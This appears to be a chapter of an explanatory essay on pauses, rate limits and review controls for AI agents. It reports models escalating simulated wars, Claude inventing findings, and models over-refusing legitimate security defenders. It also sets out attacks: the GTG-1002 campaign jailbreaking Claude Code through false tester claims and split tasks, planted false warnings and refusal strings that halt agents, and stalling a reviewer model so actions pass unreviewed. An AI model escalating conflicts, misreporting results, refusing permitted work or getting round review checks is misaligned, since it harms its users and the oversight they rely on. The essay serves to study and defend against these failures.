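*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. Besides tiered slowdowns and pauses, it proposes a very small tax on each interaction between agents, because an agent that can act almost for free may flood others with offers or probe them for weaknesses. The idea comes from taxes on financial transactions, which economists have suggested to discourage rapid speculative trading.

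At a tenth of a cent per message, the tax would add two cents to a normal negotiation of 20 messages and $100 to the bill of an agent that sends 100,000. But it would not have stopped the booksellers' programs, which would have paid only 10 cents for the roughly 100 price changes that took the book from $135 to its peak. The tax also works only if something reacts to the cost. The overruns in Khan's catalogue show that agents can keep spending regardless of the cost, so the tax needs to be combined with a hard budget. The paper acknowledges that such taxes have risks and drawbacks.

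The proposal also includes stronger measures for a sudden rise in the agents' combined abilities. If one agent creates new agents too quickly, or a group uses too much computing power, the market could isolate the agents involved and impose strict quotas. In an emergency, it could turn off risky tools, such as those that let an agent modify itself, or slow all communication between agents. A trigger based on agents creating other agents would have missed the group in the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's staff had launched those agents.

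A simple model helps distinguish brakes that only delay a chain of reactions from brakes that end it. If each transaction leads to an average of g others, one starting transaction produces this total, counting itself:

**total transactions = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is below 1**

If each reaction triggers g further reactions on average, a chain with g = 0.9 averages 10 reactions in total, counting the first. With g = 1.2, the average total has no limit. If the market refuses a quarter of all reactions at random, g falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the chain dies out. If it delays every reaction by an hour, g stays at 1.2 and the chain keeps growing, only more slowly. Refusals lose their effect if agents try again, because retries bring g back up, so the market has to count retries as part of the same chain.

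Competition makes brakes harder to introduce. The paper warns that safety checks add cost and delay, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. It suggests safety certificates that let certified agents charge more. A brake that applies to every participant avoids much of this problem because no one gains by going without it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes these brakes but doesn't test them in a simulation. It names useful quantities to watch, such as the rate at which agents make new tools, but the Chinese breaker shows that a brake's effect depends heavily on its thresholds. A trial would need agents that can switch to other channels and that know a halt may come, since both can change how well a brake works.

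### Escalation in simulated conflicts

Language models have also escalated conflicts with one another in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could choose actions ranging from diplomatic messages to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario without an initial conflict, though nuclear strikes were rare.

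The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of rival powers in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side give in, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. In both studies the conflicts were fictional and the models faced no real consequences, so the results don't show how often an AI adviser would recommend escalation to a real government.

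Built-in delay could give people time to intervene between moves. If two automated systems each answer within a minute, ten exchanges take at most 20 minutes. If a rule holds every reply for a day, the same exchanges take 20 days, which leaves time for governments to call each other. But the simulated countries in Rivera and colleagues' study already acted only once a day, and they still escalated. The delay helps only if somebody examines the next move and has the power to change it.

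A delay can also hurt the side that keeps to it if the other side doesn't. A military that waits a day before disconnecting a computer under attack may lose the data on it. Operators could therefore allow reversible defensive actions immediately and delay only those that would harm the other side or can't be undone. Rival governments would still have to trust each other to follow such a rule, whereas traders on an exchange have to obey a halt.

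### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Interacting AI agents can produce the same feedback as markets, and both can move faster than people. The resemblance is closest when all of a company's agents act through a single gateway. In a hypothetical retailer described by Reid and colleagues, the inventory agent and the cash-flow agent keep reversing each other's decisions about the same orders. The gateway could count the reversals and hold an order after the third, much as an exchange pauses trading in one stock while others continue to trade.

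US regulators can halt a stock everywhere because every exchange follows the same plan. Agents working across many companies have no single exchange. An agent that loses access to one supplier's website can go to another supplier, send an email or ask another agent, and no authority can pause all these routes at once. Even with a shared plan, the 2015 halts were hard to coordinate because related securities stopped at different times.

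A sharp move in a stock's price signals to all its traders that something has changed, but a group of agents also has no equivalent shared number. A count of the agents' messages can miss a growing danger, as it would have in OpenAI's training run. Each extra measure adds false alarms, and nobody has a century of data for choosing the thresholds.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did after the Flash Crash, but a company can't take back a leaked document or an email that a customer has already read.

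Restarting paused agents is also harder than reopening a market. A reopening auction can match thousands of waiting orders because each order consists of a price and a quantity. Paused agents' waiting requests might include a payment, a database change and a question for another agent. The runtime can remove duplicates and requests that contradict each other, but a person or a reviewing model has to judge many of the rest. The operator should therefore release the requests gradually, starting with those that are easy to reverse.

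## Attackers who stay under a limit or trip it on purpose

A limit on AI agents usually applies to each account separately, so an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. If a service lets each account read 100 customer records an hour, copying 10,000 records takes 100 hours with one account but only one hour with 100 accounts, and no account exceeds its limit.

Attackers can also avoid triggering a limit by keeping their activity just below the threshold or waiting for a risk score to decay, but both methods slow them down. They can speed up the attack by splitting the work across many accounts.

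### When a new account pays for itself

If the service closes each of the attacker's accounts after five hours, an account has copied 500 records by then. At 10 cents a record, those are worth $50, so the attacker makes a profit whenever a new account costs less than that. In general:

**value of an account to the attacker = actions allowed per hour × hours until closure × value per action**

Halving the limit halves this value but also slows honest users who need the full rate. Detecting bad accounts twice as fast also halves it, without slowing anyone else.

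Password guessing shows how easily attackers can get around a limit by using many identities. In November 2013, GitHub reported that attackers had guessed users' weak passwords from nearly 40,000 internet addresses, working slowly despite its strict limits on login attempts. At one guess an hour from each address, attackers could make nearly 960,000 guesses a day. A website can also count failed logins for each account, but attackers can then try one common password on thousands of accounts, so that each has only a few failures. A count across the whole site would reveal the attack but not which logins to block.

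### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

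Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic takes this pace as proof that a model was working autonomously, since human hackers could not have kept up. But the pace doesn't distinguish a malicious agent from a legitimate one, because a developer running several agents in parallel can also make several requests a second. An attacker can also make the rate look ordinary by splitting it across accounts. Three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 accounts, is only six a minute per account. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group used or whether any of them reached a rate limit.

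Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't explain which measurement led to the detection. It then spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it identified them. A limit that slowed Claude to a tenth of its speed would have made the one-to-four-hour task take 10 to 40 hours. A state-backed group could probably have accepted that delay, but Anthropic would have had more time to notice the attack.

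Outsiders can't check most of this account, because the report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as internet addresses that other companies could look for in their own records. Some security experts called the report a marketing stunt, according to *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a commentary on the website Stork.AI. The commentary is weak, second-hand evidence of what the critics argued. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues known attacks, lists the campaign but says only that the group is "likely" linked to China. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The request rates are among the more credible figures, since Anthropic could measure them on its own servers.

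### Limits that cover many accounts

A service can limit how fast all accounts together read from a database. Suppose 50 honest users each want 10 records an hour, while an attacker's 100 accounts each request 100. The table compares four ways to set the limit:

| Limit | Attacker's time for 10,000 records | Share of honest requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 100 an hour for each account | 1 hour | 100% |
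| 1,000 an hour in total, first come, first served | 10.5 hours | 9.5% |
| 1,000 an hour in total, divided equally between accounts | 15 hours | 67% |
| 1,000 an hour in total, with at most 100 for all new accounts together | 100 hours | 100%, if no honest user is new |

A simple shared limit slows the theft but lets the attacker crowd out almost everyone else. Equal shares are fairer, although the attacker can get more of the total by adding accounts. The separate allowance for new accounts works best here, but an honest newcomer would get only about one record an hour during the attack. An attacker can also get around that allowance by preparing accounts months ahead or stealing old ones.

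Another option is to apply one limit to all accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, for example. This can severely restrict honest users, because everyone in an office may share one address. If 300 employees share a limit of 100 records an hour, each gets an average of one record every three hours. The same limit would barely slow an attacker with 40,000 addresses.

A service can also make accounts harder to obtain by requiring a deposit, a phone number or proof of identity. If each account requires a refundable $50 deposit, the attacker with 100 accounts has to put down $5,000, which the service keeps if it bans the accounts. That would deter a petty thief but not a state. An honest customer banned by mistake would also lose $50, and identity checks exclude people without the right documents.

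Companies can limit their own agents more easily, because they issue the identities and can make each person's agents share one limit. A company-wide cap is still useful, since OpenAI itself launched the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Account lockout as an attack

Some websites lock an account after too many wrong passwords. If five wrong passwords lock it for 30 minutes, an attacker gets at most 240 guesses a day. But anyone who knows the username can keep the owner out by entering five wrong passwords every half hour. Keeping all 1,000 employees of a company locked out this way takes fewer than three login attempts a second.

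Longer lockouts let an attacker keep the owner out with fewer wrong passwords. If the first lockout lasts 30 minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, the attacker needs only 25 wrong passwords to trigger five lockouts, which keep the owner out for 15.5 hours.

The website can reduce the damage by counting failed logins separately for devices the owner has used before. The owner can then still log in from a familiar laptop while strangers' attempts are blocked, but has to wait or prove their identity another way when using a new phone.

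Attackers may also be able to trigger an agent's pauses on purpose. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, so an attacker might be able to stop an agent by planting text that leads it to attempt three forbidden actions.

### The low-rate attack on TCP

An attacker can also exploit the waiting time that follows a failure. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed this for TCP, the protocol that controls most data transfers on the internet. When a TCP sender loses many packets at once, it treats the loss as a sign of congestion. It stops sending for at least one second, then tries again with a single packet. If that packet is also lost, the wait doubles.

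The attacker sends a short burst of traffic that fills the network link and causes heavy losses. All the affected senders stop. About a second later they try again, just as the next burst arrives. The attacker is silent most of the time, yet the senders hardly get anything through. If the minimum wait is m seconds and the bursts are T seconds apart, with T at least as long as m, the senders can use roughly this share of the link:

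**share left for the senders = (T − m) / T**

With a one-second wait, they get nothing when the bursts are one second apart, a third of the link at 1.5 seconds and half at two seconds. In practice, the most damaging interval was slightly over a second. Kuzmanovic and Knightly measured the effect on a large file transfer and averaged three runs of each experiment:

| Attacker's location | Bursts | Attacker's average rate | Transfer speed without attack | Transfer speed under attack |
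|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same local network as the sender | 0.2 s every 1.2 s | 1.67 Mb/s | 6.6 Mb/s | 0.78 Mb/s |
| Another network on the same campus | 0.1 s every 1.1 s | 0.91 Mb/s | 9.8 Mb/s | 0.8 Mb/s |
| Another Swiss city | 0.1 s every 1.1 s | 0.91 Mb/s | 9.8 Mb/s | 1.2 Mb/s |

In the last experiment, the attacker used about 9% of the link's capacity on average and cut the transfer speed by 88%. These tests were small because the attack disrupts real networks. *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* later reported that, on a test network, such attacks disrupted the connections routers use to exchange routes.

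Limits on average traffic are a poor defence against attacks that come in short bursts. Kuzmanovic and Knightly simulated a router that detects and throttles unusually heavy senders, and it had no noticeable effect on the attack when the bursts came at the most damaging interval. In one set of simulations, the router began to detect the attacker only when each burst lasted 0.3 seconds. A router that measured traffic over shorter periods would catch more attacks but also throttle honest senders whose traffic comes in bursts.

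Randomised timers help somewhat. Suppose each sender picks a minimum wait between a and b seconds. The attacker's best choice is then a burst every b seconds, and n senders together can use about this share of the link:

**share left for n senders = n / (n + 1) × (b − a) / b**

If the waits vary between 1 and 1.5 seconds, a single sender gets about 17% of the link's capacity and a large group gets about 33%. If they vary between 1 and 3 seconds, a large group gets about 67%, but honest senders wait an average of two seconds after an ordinary failure. Kuzmanovic and Knightly concluded that randomisation can weaken the attack but not prevent it. Later tests found that some methods of managing router queues also counter it.

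Cool-downs for agents could be vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose ten calls within five seconds trigger a five-minute cool-down. An attacker who can provoke such a burst needs to do so for only five seconds out of every 305, or less than 2% of the time, to keep the agent idle. Randomizing the length of the cool-down makes it harder to predict when the agent will resume work, but this doesn't help if the attacker can see when it does.

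### False warnings that stop honest agents

Attackers don't need precise timing if they can put text where an agent will read it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, an early study of the problem from 2024, showed that attackers could use false alarms from a model's safeguards to block legitimate requests.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this on agents with 51 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task were legitimate, but one included a false "urgent compliance hold" in a document or another text that the agent read. The notice even described itself as unverified. Xiao counted how often an agent completed the clean version but failed the one with the warning, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction to stop at any sign of risk:

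| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instruction to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.4's figures partly reflect other failures, because its success on clean tasks fell from 88% to 71% with the cautious instructions.

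Xiao also told agents to check a warning against official records or the document itself before stopping. On 15 document tasks with a false warning, Gemini completed 100% with ordinary instructions, 13% with cautious instructions and 100% with the check. The rates were 80%, 27% and 100% for DeepSeek, and 67%, 33% and 73% for GPT-5.4. Most of the gain from the check therefore came from undoing the harm from the cautious instructions. In 16 publishing tasks, two of the three models did slightly worse with the check than with ordinary instructions.

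The check also needs reliable records. Xiao supplied labels showing how trustworthy each source was, but a real system would have to determine this itself. When the official record listed the document as on hold, agents stopped in at least 93% of the document tasks. That was the right decision given the record, but an attacker who can change the record can still stop the agent. Each result comes from few tasks and, with some exceptions for GPT-5.4, one run per task.

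Attackers have reportedly used a simpler method outside the laboratory. Anthropic published a test string that makes Claude refuse to continue, so that developers can check how their software handles refusals. Frichette warned on the website Hacking the Cloud that anyone who plants this string in material Claude reads can force repeated refusals until someone clears the conversation history. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a first-person blog post, reports that someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page and that an agent's scheduled run ended each time it fetched the page. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and the string may no longer work, since Frichette now keeps the warning online only for historical purposes. A runtime could limit the damage by skipping any page that has already ended a run.

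### Stalling the reviewer

Many agents have to wait for a second model to approve each action. An attacker can therefore stop an agent by making that model's reviews take too long. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this in *From Shield to Target* (2026), using planted text that triggered very long safety analyses. In tests of a web agent on ten shopping tasks, the attack raised the average review time from 1.3 to 35.3 seconds per step.

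A time limit on reviews creates a new problem, because the runtime has to decide what to do with an action that nobody has approved. Zhou and colleagues tried both answers with a limit of 30 seconds:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Effect of the timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | None |
| Attack, action allowed after a timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 reviews timed out, and the agent submitted a payment without review |
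| Attack, action blocked after a timeout | 3 of 10 | The runtime blocked 34 of 55 actions |

With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be due to chance. The unreviewed payment matters more because it shows that an attacker who can only delay a safeguard may still get past it.

The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In another test, several agents shared one reviewer, and a single poisoned case occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited about two minutes, and the system's total output fell by 23.3%. For a coding agent, Zhou and colleagues estimate that a poisoned project file could raise total review time for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes, and the file would affect every later session that read it.

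The tests used research systems and mostly older models, so they don't show how well current commercial reviewers would perform. Zhou and colleagues found that a common filter for malicious text missed the attack and that stronger reasoning models could produce even longer analyses.

### Failing open or closed

Instead of failing open, a control can fail closed, which means that it blocks any action it can't decide on. If p is the chance that an unreviewed action is harmful, blocking is the cheaper choice when:

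**p × cost of a harmful action > (1 − p) × cost of delaying a harmless one**

Suppose a harmful action costs $500 and a needless delay costs $1. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, allowing unreviewed actions while the control is down costs an average of $0.50 each and blocking them costs about $1, so it makes sense to fail open. But an attacker who can make the control fail will do so when a harmful action is ready. If one in ten of the actions during such a failure is harmful, allowing them costs an average of $50 each and blocking them costs $0.90. Developers should therefore estimate the share of harmful actions from failures that an attacker has caused, since an estimate from ordinary outages will be too low.

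A runtime can treat actions differently while the reviewer is stalled. For example, it could let an agent keep reading public pages but hold its payments. An attacker could then still delay payments, but couldn't get one through without review.

A false pause also often harms someone other than the person who set the limit. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations between language models and people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, even though all of them were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words. Defenders often need these words to describe an attack, so they lose help when they have the least time.

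Operators can spare honest users some of this disruption by pausing as little work as possible. If a document contains a suspicious warning, the runtime can set that document aside and let the agent continue with the others. If agents share a reviewer, each agent can have its own queue and a cap on review time, so that one poisoned case doesn't hold up the rest. A customer whose agent has been paused also needs a quick way to reach someone who can lift the pause, and the operator has to pay for that person's time.
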